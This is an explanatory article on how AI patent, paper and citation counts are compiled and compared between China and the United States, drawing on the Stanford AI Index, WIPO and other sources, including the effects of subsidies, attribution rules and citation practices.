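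Countries' shares of the papers accepted at ICLR, held in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, depend heavily on how credit is divided. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported on an analysis of more than 5,000 accepted papers by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy. In a chart that spread widely on social media, mainland China had about 44% of the papers from the top 50 institutions, the United States about 32% and Hong Kong 7.7%. Tsinghua University in Beijing had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford.

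That chart used whole counting, with full credit for each institution rather than each country. Lopushanskyy also tried fractional counting, which put the United States slightly ahead, with 28.3% of the total to mainland China's 28.1%. Hong Kong is again counted separately, and adding even a small part of its share would put China back in front.

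## China's share of newly granted AI patents

China's lead over the United States is far larger in patents than in papers or citations. According to Stanford HAI, China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. The ratio was 2.4 to 1 in papers and 1.6 to 1 in citations. The April and revised editions have the same patent figures.

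China's share here is the share granted by the Chinese patent office, so a Korean company's patent can count as Chinese and a Chinese company's patent can count as American. This probably makes little difference to China's lead, but it distorts the figures for some smaller countries and the per-capita ranking.

### How the Index team finds AI patents

PATSTAT's records include each patent's title, abstract, dates and technical field. The Index team uses two methods to identify AI patents among those granted since 2010.

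The first is a keyword search of titles and abstracts. The team machine-translates texts in other languages, then removes common words and reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "networks" matches "network". To build the keyword list, it asked AI models for suggestions, added terms from existing lists and used word embeddings to find synonyms. It checked some results by hand to remove false matches.

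The second method relies on the codes that patent offices use to sort inventions by technology. The team compiled a list of codes that indicate AI, drawing partly on earlier work by the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). It then combined the results of both methods, so a patent apparently needs to be identified by only one of them to count as an AI patent.

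Like the count of papers, the patent count includes any patent that involves AI, even if it doesn't advance AI. One of Stanford HAI's examples is a Chinese patent for software that uses machine learning to divide computing power among several services. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind technology.

Unlike the count of papers, the patent count includes documents in every language, so it does not leave out work written in Chinese. But the keyword search depends on translation quality, and the appendix gives no error rate for the procedure.

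Counting grants also leaves out applications that offices rejected or have yet to decide on. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) cites figures from the data company IFI Claims showing 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025 and 107,279 grants.

China protects technical inventions with both invention patents, which undergo substantive examination, and utility models, which are easier to obtain and expire sooner. The appendix does not specify whether the Index team excludes utility models.

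### Which country gets the credit

A company that wants to protect an invention in several countries usually ends up with several patents for it, so the Index team groups these patents into a family and counts each family once.

It then assigns the family to the "publication authority of the earliest recorded grant publication", meaning whichever office granted a patent first. Stanford HAI's comparison of national patent portfolios therefore lists the European Patent Office and WIPO alongside countries. WIPO handles international applications but does not grant patents, so a few records in the data may not be grants.

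Suppose that a company in Seoul invents a speech recognition system and files for a patent in South Korea in 2021, then in China and the United States. All the inventors live in South Korea. The Chinese office grants its patent in 2024, and the other two follow in 2025. The country that gets the credit depends on the rule:

| Rule | Country credited |
|---|---|
| Office that granted first (AI Index) | China |
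| Office that received the first application | South Korea |
| Home of the inventors | South Korea |
| Every office that granted a patent | China, South Korea and the United States, once each |

All of these rules are in use. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025) explains that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assigns a patent family to the office where the applicant first filed. That dataset covers more than 360,000 AI families, but the published series ends in 2020, so it cannot be used to check the Index's result for 2024.

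*Priority patent families granted in artificial intelligence* (2026), from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, draws on PATSTAT, as the Index does, but locates each patent family by the inventors named on the original patent. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts every AI patent that the Chinese and American patent offices grant, without grouping them into families.

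The rule can greatly affect a country's count. An invention by engineers in Bangalore counts as American in the Index if the USPTO is the first to grant a patent on it. The Index credits India with about 530 AI patents in 2024. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026) credits it with 954, even though that figure covers only international patents. The two sources define AI differently, which may explain some of the gap.

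Switzerland has 110.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, the most of the 21 countries that Stanford HAI compares. Yet it has only 0.21 AI patents per 100,000 people, or roughly 19 in all. Swiss inventors can apply to the European Patent Office, and the Index does not count patents that this office grants first as Swiss.

The American total includes foreign inventions too. Samsung filed more AI patent applications in the United States in 2025 than any other company, with 682 to Google's 671, according to IPWatchdog. When the USPTO is the first office to grant a patent on a Samsung invention, the Index counts that patent as American.

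The distortion is probably smaller for China. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) notes that Chinese applicants typically file most of their patents at home, so the office that grants them is usually in the same country as the inventors. Foreign companies' inventions still add to China's total when the Chinese office approves them first, but Stanford HAI does not report how many there are.

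### Growth in China and decline elsewhere

China's share of newly granted AI patents has risen from under 20% to almost three-quarters over the past decade. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015. The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose about 34-fold, from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024.

American AI patenting also grew for most of that time, but more slowly. The previous edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index found that AI patents per person increased nearly sevenfold in the United States and 64-fold in China between 2013 and 2023.

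The most recent year looks different. The table compares the totals for 2024 with those for 2023, which are calculated from the shares in the previous edition:

| | Patents, 2023 | Share, 2023 | Patents, 2024 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85,400 | 69.7% | 97,990 | 74.2% |
| United States | 17,300 | 14.2% | 15,920 | 12.1% |
| Europe | 3,400 | 2.8% | 3,890 | 3.0% |
| India | 450 | 0.4% | 530 | 0.4% |
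| Rest of the world | 15,900 | 13.0% | 13,660 | 10.4% |

China's total of newly granted AI patents grew by about 15%, while the total for all other countries fell by about 8%. All of the net growth therefore came from China. The American total also fell by about 8%, so both that decline and China's growth reduced the American share.

The exact changes are uncertain because the team has revised its data. Stanford HAI says that grants worldwide rose by 8.2% in 2024, but the totals in the two editions differ by only 7.0%, so the team must have lowered its 2023 total to about 121,200. Our World in Data also warns that some patent offices take years to release their records, so some of the decline outside China could disappear later.

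The American decline is probably real, however. IPWatchdog reports that IFI Claims also found a drop of about 7% in American AI grants since 2023. Fang and colleagues describe a fall in American patenting since 2020 in AI and other technologies.

### Patents per head

South Korea received the most AI patents per capita in 2024, with 14.3 per 100,000 people. Luxembourg was second with 12.3, followed by China with 7.0, the United States with 4.7 and Japan with 4.3. Stanford HAI's text mistakenly gives the first three figures as percentages.

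China is granted about 50% more AI patents per person than the United States, so its lead in patents is not just a result of its larger population. The United States, however, produces more AI papers per person.

The top two places are less informative. South Korea's rate corresponds to about 7,400 patents and Luxembourg's to only about 80, so a few dozen patents more or less would change Luxembourg's position. The rates also divide the patents an office grants by the country's population, although many of the inventors may live elsewhere. South Korea's rate was 17.3 patents per 100,000 people in 2023, according to Stanford HAI, so its lead over China shrank from 11.2 to 7.4 in one year.

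### Small errors in the published totals

Stanford HAI's text lists 15,290 patents for the United States, while the chart shows 15,920. The chart is almost certainly right, because 15,920 matches both the American share of 12.1% and the rate of 4.7 per 100,000 people. The text probably has two digits swapped.

The regional totals in the chart also add up to about 131,990, which is 870 more than the stated world total. According to a footnote in the appendix, duplicate records of the same patent family sometimes remain in the data, and the team removes them separately for each chart. This probably explains the difference, because a family whose duplicate records belong to two countries would count once in the world total but twice in the chart of countries.

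The shares are percentages of the larger sum, but the error is too small to matter. China's share would be 74.7% if it were a percentage of the stated total, and 74.1% if all 870 extra patents were China's and the team removed them.

China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* gives a third number for China, 97,206 of the 131,121 patents, or 74.1%. That is about 800 fewer patents than in the chart, and the number's origin is unclear.

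### Other counts of AI patents

Independent counts of AI patents differ widely. IFI Claims found that annual grants worldwide first passed 100,000 in 2025, whereas the Index counted 122,511 for 2023. IPWatchdog's summary of the IFI Claims count does not break down the world total by country, so it cannot be used to check China's share.

WIPO counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, over three times the Index's total for 2024. Its count is higher mainly because a family can be published before any office has approved it. Patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing.

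But WIPO's number is also twice the 209,518 applications that IFI Claims counted for the same year, even though WIPO's data come partly from IFI Claims. WIPO groups applications into families, which should make its count smaller, so it must be using a much broader definition of AI, although differences in how the two assign applications to years may also contribute.

WIPO breaks down its figures by country only for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. Inventors in China accounted for more than 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, or about 76%. This is close to China's 74.2% share in the Index, although WIPO counts by inventor location and the Index by patent office. The similarity is the best evidence that China's lead does not depend on the Index's counting method.

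The comparison is approximate. WIPO's figures include applications that may never be granted, and generative AI makes up less than 9% of the AI patent families published in 2025. WIPO also counts a family with inventors in two countries once for each country, much as the Index counts a joint paper.

American inventors published about 1,185 generative AI patent families in 2023 and 4,380 in 2025, which raised their share of the world total from about 8.5% to 11.6%. China's output grew by 64% a year, about as fast as the world total, so its share hardly changed. If patent offices approve these applications at similar rates, the American share of granted generative AI patents should rise over the next few years.

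A single company can also quickly change counts of applications. Japan's generative AI patent families increased from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. The technology investor SoftBank filed nearly 3,000 of them, virtually all in 2023. They made SoftBank the world's largest owner of generative AI patent families, ahead of the Chinese company Tencent, before it was clear how many of its applications would succeed.

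The largest patent holders are often not the developers of the best-known models. The insurer Ping An has 2,240 generative AI patent families, and State Grid, China's national electricity company, has 1,144. IPWatchdog reports that DeepSeek has no patents or applications anywhere, so China's 74.2% share includes nothing from it. OpenAI filed 35 applications worldwide in 2025, and Anthropic filed eight. Some AI companies prefer to keep their methods secret, since a patent application eventually makes the invention public.

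### Where 69.7% and 4 to 1 come from

Some coverage of the 2026 edition gives a lower figure for China. The Next Web wrote that Chinese entities "filed 69.7% of all AI patents worldwide", but that is China's share for 2023, from the previous edition. The figure is also for patents granted, not filed, and is based on which office granted them, so many of the owners could be foreign.

*China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI), says that China was issuing nearly four times as many AI patents a year as the United States by 2023. Readers could also mistake this figure for the Index's, which comes from a different part of the university. The brief summarises the study by Fang and colleagues, who counted 183,302 AI patents granted by the Chinese office that year and 48,197 granted by the American one.

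Part of the difference from the Index's ratio of 6 to 1 is due to the year. In 2023, the Index's own ratio was about 5 to 1:

| AI patents granted in 2023 | AI Index | Stanford SCCEI brief |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85,400 | 183,302 |
| United States | 17,300 | 48,197 |
| Ratio | 4.9 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |

The study counts about twice as many patents for China as the Index does, and nearly three times as many for the United States. One likely reason is that the study does not group patents into families. If the Chinese office approves an invention in 2022 and the American office approves it in 2023, the Index counts it only for China. Fang and colleagues count it once for each country, which adds to the American total if companies often seek American protection for inventions they have already patented elsewhere.

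The definition of AI is another reason. Fang and colleagues trained a language model on American patents that experts had labelled, then applied it to both countries' patents. It classified about one in five patents granted in 2023 as AI. By the Index's definition, the proportion would be less than one in ten in both countries.

Fang and colleagues report that, in a test, 97.0% of the patents their model labelled as AI were about AI, and that it found 91.3% of all the AI patents. The figures for an earlier USPTO model were 40.5% and 37.5%. This criticism of the USPTO model applies only loosely to the Index, whose team used some classification codes from the USPTO's research but ran its own keyword search.

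The new model's accuracy on Chinese patents is less certain, because the test used only American ones. The researchers instead checked whether the Chinese patents the model selected cited American AI patents and used similar vocabulary. Both checks supported the model, but neither measures how often it is wrong.

The Index's method is better for counting inventions because it includes each one only once, while the study's method is better for comparing how many AI patents the two offices issue. The study excludes China's utility models.

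The study also shows that the Chinese office has granted more AI patents a year than the American one only since 2020. From 2010 to 2023, the Chinese office granted 651,629 in total, almost as many as the American office's 659,504.

AI made up a similar share of Chinese and American patents in 2023, at 20.5% and 21.2% of those in the study. The Chinese office granted 3.9 times as many patents as the American office across all technologies, almost the same ratio as for AI patents alone.

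## Why China grants so many AI patents

The count by Fang and colleagues suggests that China has many AI patents mainly because it grants many patents of every kind. It grants so many partly because Chinese research and industry have grown, and partly because local governments spent years paying companies and universities to patent, on top of national tax breaks.

China files many patent applications even for the size of its economy. Its residents filed 4,977 per $100 billion of GDP in 2024, compared with 1,053 in the United States, according to WIPO's *Patents highlights*. But Japan's rate was 4,150, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that subsidies are responsible.

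### From filing to grant

Suppose a small company in Haining, a city in eastern China, develops AI software that spots flaws in fabric. It applies for a patent at the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the national patent office.

Many local governments used to pay applicants for filing patent applications. From 2007, Beijing offered up to 5,000 yuan (about $770) for each invention patent application. Most such subsidies did not depend on approval, according to IIPLA's *China Moves to Eliminate Patent Subsidies Amid Shift Toward Quality Over Quantity*. These payments encourage weak applications, some of which pass examination.

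A CNIPA examiner then decides whether the software is new and inventive enough. According to China Daily's *China Reports Rise in Patents and Stronger IP Enforcement* (2026), the average wait for invention patents has dropped from 20 months at the end of 2020 to 15 months. While the wait is falling, the office grants more patents a year than it otherwise would. If applications arrive at a steady rate, cutting the wait by five months over five years means deciding 65 months' worth of applications in 60 months, or about 8% more.

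Some applicants can get patents even faster through CNIPA's 83 protection centres, which screen applications in advance so that examiners can process them quickly. The centres cover all the industries the government considers strategic, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *我国高价值发明专利拥有量达236万件* (2026). Faster grants also help China in the AI Index, which credits an invention to the first office that grants a patent on it.

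A company may qualify for a reward when CNIPA, China's patent office, grants it a patent. The National Law Review reported that the city of Haining offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for every ten invention patents granted. This gave a company with one broad invention a reason to split it into ten narrow ones. Counting patent families does not correct for this, because ten separate inventions count as ten families.

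Patents can also lower a company's taxes by helping it qualify as a "High and New Technology Enterprise", which pays 15% corporate income tax instead of the usual 25%. Patents are only one of the conditions for this status. For a profitable company, the tax break can be worth far more than the subsidies. With a taxable profit of 10 million yuan, the Haining company would save 1 million yuan a year, ten times the city's reward for ten patents.

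Fang and colleagues describe a common concern that Chinese universities and state-owned companies patent partly to meet administrative targets, and so produce patents of little economic use. These institutions matter more for AI patents in China than in the United States. Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and the electricity company State Grid are among China's leading holders of AI patents, while most of the leading American holders are large technology companies such as IBM and Microsoft.

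### Does the Index include utility models?

For some inventions, a company can apply for a utility model instead of an invention patent. A utility model is easier to get and protects a product's shape or structure for ten years, whereas an invention patent can also protect a method and lasts twenty. China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases the 2025 Statistical Monitoring Report* (2026) notes that CNIPA excludes utility models when it identifies the industries that patent most intensively.

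China grants more utility models than invention patents, so including them could inflate its total in the Index. Stanford HAI does not say whether it includes them, but three pieces of evidence suggest that they make little difference:

- Fang and colleagues excluded them and still found more than twice as many Chinese AI patents in 2023 as the Index did.
- Utility models are mostly for physical products. Three categories, covering everyday goods, industrial operations and transport, and buildings, made up 60% of utility models in 2025 but only 29% of invention patents, according to CNIPA's *Patent Grants for Invention and Utility Model by Sections of IPC (2025)*. Much of AI is software, which utility models do not protect on its own.
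- China's AI patents in the Index grew by about 15% in 2024. Grants of invention patents grew by a similar 13.5%, while grants of utility models fell by 4%.

Even if the Index includes some utility models, removing them would put the United States ahead only if they made up 84% of China's AI patents.

### The end of subsidies

In January 2021, CNIPA ordered local governments to stop paying for patent applications. In its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating* (2021), CNIPA admitted that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators" and that abnormal applications were wasting public resources. Filing subsidies had to end by 30 June 2021, but local governments could keep rewarding granted patents until 2025, according to China IP Law Update. A second notice, in January 2022, required them to cut the remaining aid by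 at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

Shenzhen proposed ending its patent rewards by the end of 2023, ahead of the deadline, according to the National Law Review. But ten months after the first order, Sanya, a city on the island of Hainan, announced new payments of up to 5,000 yuan per invention patent, according to the National Law Review's *China's Sanya City Issues New Patent Subsidy Measures* (2021).

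Applications kept growing after filing subsidies ended. CNIPA received 1.8 million applications for invention patents in 2024, 9% more than in 2023 and the fifth annual increase in a row, according to WIPO. Filing subsidies therefore cannot explain the recent growth, although applications might have grown even faster with them. Tax breaks and rewards for granted patents were still available during this period.

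CNIPA also looks for "abnormal" applications, such as several that describe obviously the same invention. It investigated 597,000 of them in three rounds, about 10% of all patent applications filed in 2024, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). The number was 815,000 in 2021. The decline may mean that applicants are filing fewer abnormal applications or that CNIPA is catching a smaller share of them.

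The number of patents granted did eventually fall. Wininger (2026), in *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics*, gives these totals for all technologies:

| Granted by CNIPA | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention patents | 1,044,777 | 971,930 | −7.0% |
| Utility models | 2,009,657 | 1,461,369 | −27.3% |
| Design patents | 643,318 | 666,245 | +3.6% |

CNIPA gave no reason for the drop. Wininger suggests that the action against abnormal applications and stricter examination of utility models may have caused it, which would explain why utility models fell the most. Utility model grants had already fallen by 25% in 2023 and 4% in 2024, so they have dropped by almost half in three years.

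The evidence of a lasting decline is weaker for invention patents. Grants fell in 2025 after rising 13.5% in 2024 (China IP Law Update, *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference*, 2026), so the 2025 total was still about 6% higher than in 2023. CNIPA granted another 453,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Youth Daily. That is about 7% less than half of the 2025 total.

The latest patent data in the AI Index are from 2024, before this decline. China's count of AI patents may therefore fall in the next edition, unless AI keeps growing as a share of its patents. Such growth is quite possible, because Chinese applications for generative AI patents have increased rapidly.

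### Targets for "high-value" patents

The government still sets numerical targets, but now only for "high-value" invention patents. Its target for 2025 was 12 per 10,000 people, and China reached 16, according to CNIPA's *From Volume to Value*. By June 2026 the rate was 16.8, or 2.36 million patents. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's high-value invention patents reach 2.36 million by end-June* that the target for 2030 is more than 22.

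The label is less demanding than it sounds. Xinhua's *New-generation information technology accounts for 16.5 pct of China's total valid invention* (2026) lists several ways in which an invention patent can qualify:

- It belongs to a family with patent rights abroad.
- Its owner has kept it in force for more than ten years.
- It has won a national science and technology award or the China Patent Award.
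- It is in a strategic emerging industry, such as new-generation information technology.

CNIPA counts AI as part of new-generation information technology, so an AI patent can qualify as high-value because of its subject alone. More than 70% of high-value patents are in strategic industries. Growth in the high-value total may therefore show that Chinese patenting is moving into AI and other favoured fields, but it is weak evidence of the AI patents' quality.

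### Patents filed abroad

Filing in another country is a better sign of value, because it takes time and money and applicants tend to do it only for inventions they expect to be worth protecting there. According to WIPO, only 3.3% of the patent families that originated in China between 2020 and 2022 covered more than one office. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) puts the share of CNIPA patents that are also filed at the American or European office at 1%.

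The United States ranks above China if only inventions filed abroad are counted. Applicants from China accounted for nearly 70% of the world's patent families in 2022, and American applicants for 6.8%. But the United States had 20.6% of the families filed outside the applicant's home country in 2020 and 2021, compared with 18% for Japan and 12.4% for China. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) uses only families filed abroad in its analysis.

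These figures cover all technologies, but generative AI appears to follow the same pattern. According to WIPO, only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published worldwide in 2025 covered two or more jurisdictions. Inventors in China accounted for about three-quarters of all generative AI families published that year. Even if all the international families were Chinese, they would make up only about 12% of China's total. The true share is surely much lower, since American and Japanese companies also file abroad. Some recent patents will become international later, because applicants often file at home first.

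Chinese patents can be valuable even if few of them are also filed abroad. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) finds that China's position in AI patents weakens once quality is taken into account, but suggests that many Chinese applicants may simply be interested in their home market. WIPO also considers a low rate of foreign filing unsurprising in the world's second-largest economy. Companies from small countries such as the Netherlands have more reason to seek patents abroad.

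The size of China's home market can't fully explain why Chinese applicants file so few of their applications abroad. The American market is even larger, yet American applicants filed 46% of their applications abroad in 2024, compared with 6.9% for Chinese applicants.

Chinese companies submitted 123,714 patent applications to foreign offices in 2024, 3.6 times as many as in 2014. American applicants submitted 231,536, which was 4.7% fewer than in 2023, while China's total rose by 2.8%.

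China already leads in applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets an applicant start seeking patents in many countries with a single filing. Applicants from China filed 73,718 in 2025, up 5% from 2024, while those from the United States filed 52,617, down 3%, according to WIPO's *按原属地开列的国际专利申请（PCT 体系）*.

Subsidies also complicate this evidence. Haining offered 30,000 yuan for a foreign patent obtained through the PCT and nothing for one obtained by applying directly to a foreign office. The National Law Review suggests that such rules may be one reason China uses the PCT more than any other country. Still, China's PCT applications kept growing in 2025, the deadline for local governments to end their rewards.

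### Renewal and commercial use

Owners must pay annual fees to keep a patent in force, so they have a reason to drop patents that bring them nothing. Owners on the Chinese mainland had 5.32 million invention patents in force at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese mainland reaches 2.29m high-value invention patents in IP quality pursuit* (2026). Chen and Esposito found 6.7 million Chinese invention patents in CNIPA's records. If the two figures cover roughly the same owners, about four in five of these patents are still in force.

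The renewal rate looks high partly because most of the patents are young. CNIPA granted about 2.9 million invention patents between 2023 and 2025, including those to foreign owners. China granted few AI patents before the late 2010s, so it won't be clear until the 2030s whether owners think they are worth keeping for ten years or more.

CNIPA also surveys companies about whether they use their patents. Gu (2026), in *去年我国企业发明专利产业化率达54%*, reports that companies had put 54% of their invention patents into commercial production in 2025. The figure was 44.9% in 2020, according to China's State Council. Patents in production brought in an average of 8.72 million yuan (about $1.2 million) each, though a few very profitable ones could account for much of that average.

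The survey probably makes Chinese patents look more useful than they are. It covered 13,000 companies and 40,000 of their patents, all in force at the end of 2024, according to CNIPA's *国家知识产权局办公室关于开展2025年全国专利调查工作的通知* (2025). It therefore left out abandoned patents, which are the least likely to be in use, and it relied on the companies' own answers. An unused patent may still have value, though. Companies described 34.4% of their unused invention patents as technology held in reserve for the medium or long term.

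By the end of 2025, only 10.1% of Chinese universities' invention patents were in commercial production, along with 17.2% of those held by research institutes, according to China Daily. China's patent office, CNIPA, considers this a substantial improvement. The low rates are consistent with the concern that universities patent inventions to meet targets, but they are also partly to be expected, because university research is often far from being a product. To reduce the number of useless patents, the government has encouraged institutions to assess an invention's commercial prospects before applying.

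None of these rates is specific to AI. If AI patents follow the general pattern, many of those owned by universities are not in use.

### Research and business behind the patents

Fang and colleagues looked at AI patents in particular, estimating patents' value from how the owner's share price moved around the grant date. They reasoned that investors would pay less attention to patents that served mainly to collect subsidies. AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in both China and the United States, in every branch of AI studied. Their average value was lower in China than in the United States, partly because Chinese companies have lower market values.

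This is evidence against the view that Chinese AI patents are mostly worthless, but it covers only listed companies. It excludes universities and most small companies, where subsidies may matter more. Investors might also welcome a patent because it helps a company keep its tax status. Since the method multiplies the price movement by the company's total value, AI patents may look more valuable partly because large companies own them.

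Chinese patents also increasingly draw on Chinese science. Chen and Esposito searched the titles and abstracts of Chinese invention patents for scientific phrases that had appeared in earlier papers. In 2000, 1% of the matches were with papers from China and 32% with papers from the United States. By 2025, the shares were 26% and 17%. AI was among the fields where Chinese papers had overtaken American ones.

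The change was larger for phrases that had entered the scientific literature within the previous ten years. In 2025, 46% of these had first appeared in a Chinese paper and 12% in an American one. These figures suggest that Chinese inventors are not only repackaging old foreign ideas. But some of the increase reflects the growing number of Chinese papers, and a patent can use the latest scientific terms without containing a useful invention. Patents also filed in the United States had nearly the same share of matches with Chinese papers, 23%, so the measure does not separate the more valuable patents from the rest.

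There are also signs of commercial success. According to official figures reported by Beijing Youth Daily, foreigners paid 45.5 billion yuan to use Chinese intellectual property in the first five months of 2026, 64.9% more than a year earlier. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Announcement on the Value-added Data* (2026) reports that "patent-intensive" industries produced 13.38% of China's GDP in 2024. But industries are classified this way because they have many patents per worker, so the figure cannot show that the patents made them successful.

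Companies elsewhere also file patents in bulk and respond to tax incentives. SoftBank filed generative AI patents en masse in Japan without Chinese subsidies. Britain and the Netherlands offer a reduced tax rate only on profits connected to a patented invention, so a company saves no tax on a patent that earns nothing. In China, high-tech status lowers the tax on a company's entire profit, which gives companies a reason to obtain patents they never intend to use.

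## Whose AI patents are cited most

According to Stanford HAI, American patents received 51.9% of forward citations (references from later patents) to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Japan had 6.9%, South Korea 4.8% and Europe 4.2%. The claim that the United States has "higher-impact patents" is based mainly on these shares.

American patents are also less likely to go uncited. About 19% have no citations ten years after publication, compared with 32% for Japan, 35% for Europe, 42% for South Korea and 44% for China.

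American AI patents probably have more influence on average than Chinese ones, but how much more is very uncertain. Depending on the method, the average American patent receives between about 2 and 23 times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

### How to read the curve of first citations

The figures of 19% and 44% come from a chart that plots, for each country, the probability that a patent of a given age has not yet been cited. Each curve starts at 100% on publication and falls as patents receive their first citations, so a steep curve means that later inventors cite a country's patents quickly. The curve's height at ten years is the share of patents still uncited.

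Most AI patents are too recent for anyone to observe them for ten years. A patent published in 2023 may have no citations now but receive one in 2027. Stanford HAI deals with this by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. The formula is:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to age t

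Here n is the number of patents still uncited and under observation just before a given age, and d is the number first cited at that age.

Suppose 100 patents are published and 40 are cited in their first year, which leaves 60% uncited. Of the remaining 60 patents, 20 are only a year old, so they drop out of the calculation. If 10 of the other 40 are cited in their second year, 75% remain uncited. The estimated share still uncited after two years is 60% × 75%, or 45%, although 50 of the original 100 patents are uncited so far.

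The share of Chinese AI patents with no citations today is almost certainly higher than 44%, because so many of them are new. The 44% estimate also assumes that new patents will attract citations at the same rate as older ones did. That is a big assumption for China, since the later part of its curve depends on the small number of AI patents it had in the early 2010s.

A similar gap appears in *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), an economics paper that links the AI Index's patents from 2010 to 2023 to the companies and universities that applied for them. About 15% of American patents had no citations, compared with 37% of Chinese and 40% of South Korean ones. Chinese patents received their first citations about as quickly as Japanese and European ones for the first two years after publication, then fell behind.

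These curves are better evidence than the shares of total citations, because they account for the age of patents and a few famous inventions cannot dominate them. But they don't correct for differences in how many references patents list.

### Fifteen years of citations and one year of grants

Stanford HAI contrasts the American share of citations with the country's 12.1% share of patents, which makes American patents look more influential than they are. The citation share covers patents from 15 years, but the 12.1% covers only 2024, when the American share of patents was far below its 2015 peak of 42.8%.

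Stanford HAI does not publish the American share of grants for the whole period, but the data in *Owning the Intelligence* allow an estimate. American applicants received 80,371 of the roughly 414,000 AI patents with a known applicant from 2010 to 2023, or 19%. Chinese applicants received 220,463, or 53%. Adding the Index's figures for 2024 gives the following shares:

| | Share of grants, 2024 | Share of grants, 2010–24 (estimate) | Share of citations, 2010–24 |
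|---|---|---|---|
| China | 74.2% | 58% | 29.8% |
| United States | 12.1% | 18% | 51.9% |

The estimate is rough because it locates patents by applicant up to 2023 but by patent office in 2024. In a separate count, republished in Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing AI Patents by Country*, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the United States' share of AI patents granted from 2010 to 2022 at 23%. That share would be lower if it included 2023 and 2024.

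The early years are the most uncertain. In the Georgetown data, China overtook the United States in 2013, two years before the American share peaked in the Index. But even if the United States had received 42.8% of all AI patents in every year up to 2022, its share for the full 15 years would be about 30%, well below its share of citations.

Based on the 2024 shares, the average American patent appears to receive about 11 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. The ratio drops to about 6 to 1 with the estimated shares for all 15 years. *Owning the Intelligence*, which uses the same period and the same definition of nationality for both patents and citations, gives a ratio of 4.8 to 1, with 14.3 citations per American patent and 3.0 per Chinese patent.

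The American share of citations is also lower in that paper, at 47%. One likely reason is that the Index assigns patents to countries by patent office, so it counts some foreign companies' inventions as American.

Even the lower ratio is biased towards the United States, because older patents have had more time to be cited. Of the AI patents each country granted over these 15 years, China granted nearly three-fifths in 2023 and 2024, while the United States granted about a third. Some of these recent patents could be cited before they were granted, because their applications were already public, but most had little time to be cited.

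### Why American patents list more references

Applicants to the USPTO, the American patent office, have a "duty of candor" to disclose any earlier work they know of that could affect whether their invention deserves a patent. If they deliberately hide something important, a court can refuse to enforce the patent, so lawyers tend to list anything that might be relevant. Examiners then add more references, often to show why the patent should cover less than the applicant wanted. At most other offices, including China's, examiners supply most of the references, and the lists are shorter.

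Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2021), in *Patent Quality*, studied patents that the USPTO granted from 2001 to 2004. On average, the applicants had listed 7.2 earlier patents and the examiners 5.0. Applicants' lists varied much more in length. Half had no more than one patent, and the longest had 747. In the ten years after they were granted, the patents received an average of 6.5 citations from later applicants and 3.4 from later examiners. About two-thirds of the citations therefore came from applicants, who had a legal duty to disclose what they knew.

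AI patents show a similar difference between countries. *Owning the Intelligence* includes a table of citations among the United States, China, Japan, the European Union and South Korea, which together account for about 93% of citations to AI patents. American patents made about 948,000 of these citations and Chinese patents about 810,000, although China had far more AI patents. That is 11.8 citations for every American AI patent granted, compared with 3.7 for every Chinese one. The citing patents need not be about AI, so these ratios don't exactly measure how many references each patent lists.

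### Two countries with equally good patents

Long reference lists can make a country look more influential if its inventors mostly cite each other. Suppose two countries each grant 100 patents of the same quality. Each patent lists 30 references in Country A and five in Country B. In both countries, 80% of the references are to domestic patents.

| | Citations to Country A | Citations to Country B | Total |
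|---|---|---|---|
| From Country A's patents | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| From Country B's patents | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total received | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |

Country A receives 71% of all citations, or 2.5 times as many per patent as Country B, even though its patents are no better.

This result requires both long reference lists and home bias. If inventors in both countries split their references evenly between the two, each country would receive 1,750 citations, however many references each patent listed.

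The United States resembles Country A. In the table of citations among the five economies, 80% of the references in American patents are to other American patents. Chinese patents contain fewer references, 73% of which are domestic.

### Do American patents cite Chinese ones more than the reverse?

Stanford HAI says that American filings frequently cite Chinese patents, whereas American patents "appear far less often in Chinese ones". Even if true, this would not be strong evidence against the claim that American patents have more impact, because the gap could arise from American patents listing more references. In the example above, Country A cites Country B's patents six times as often as the reverse for that reason alone.

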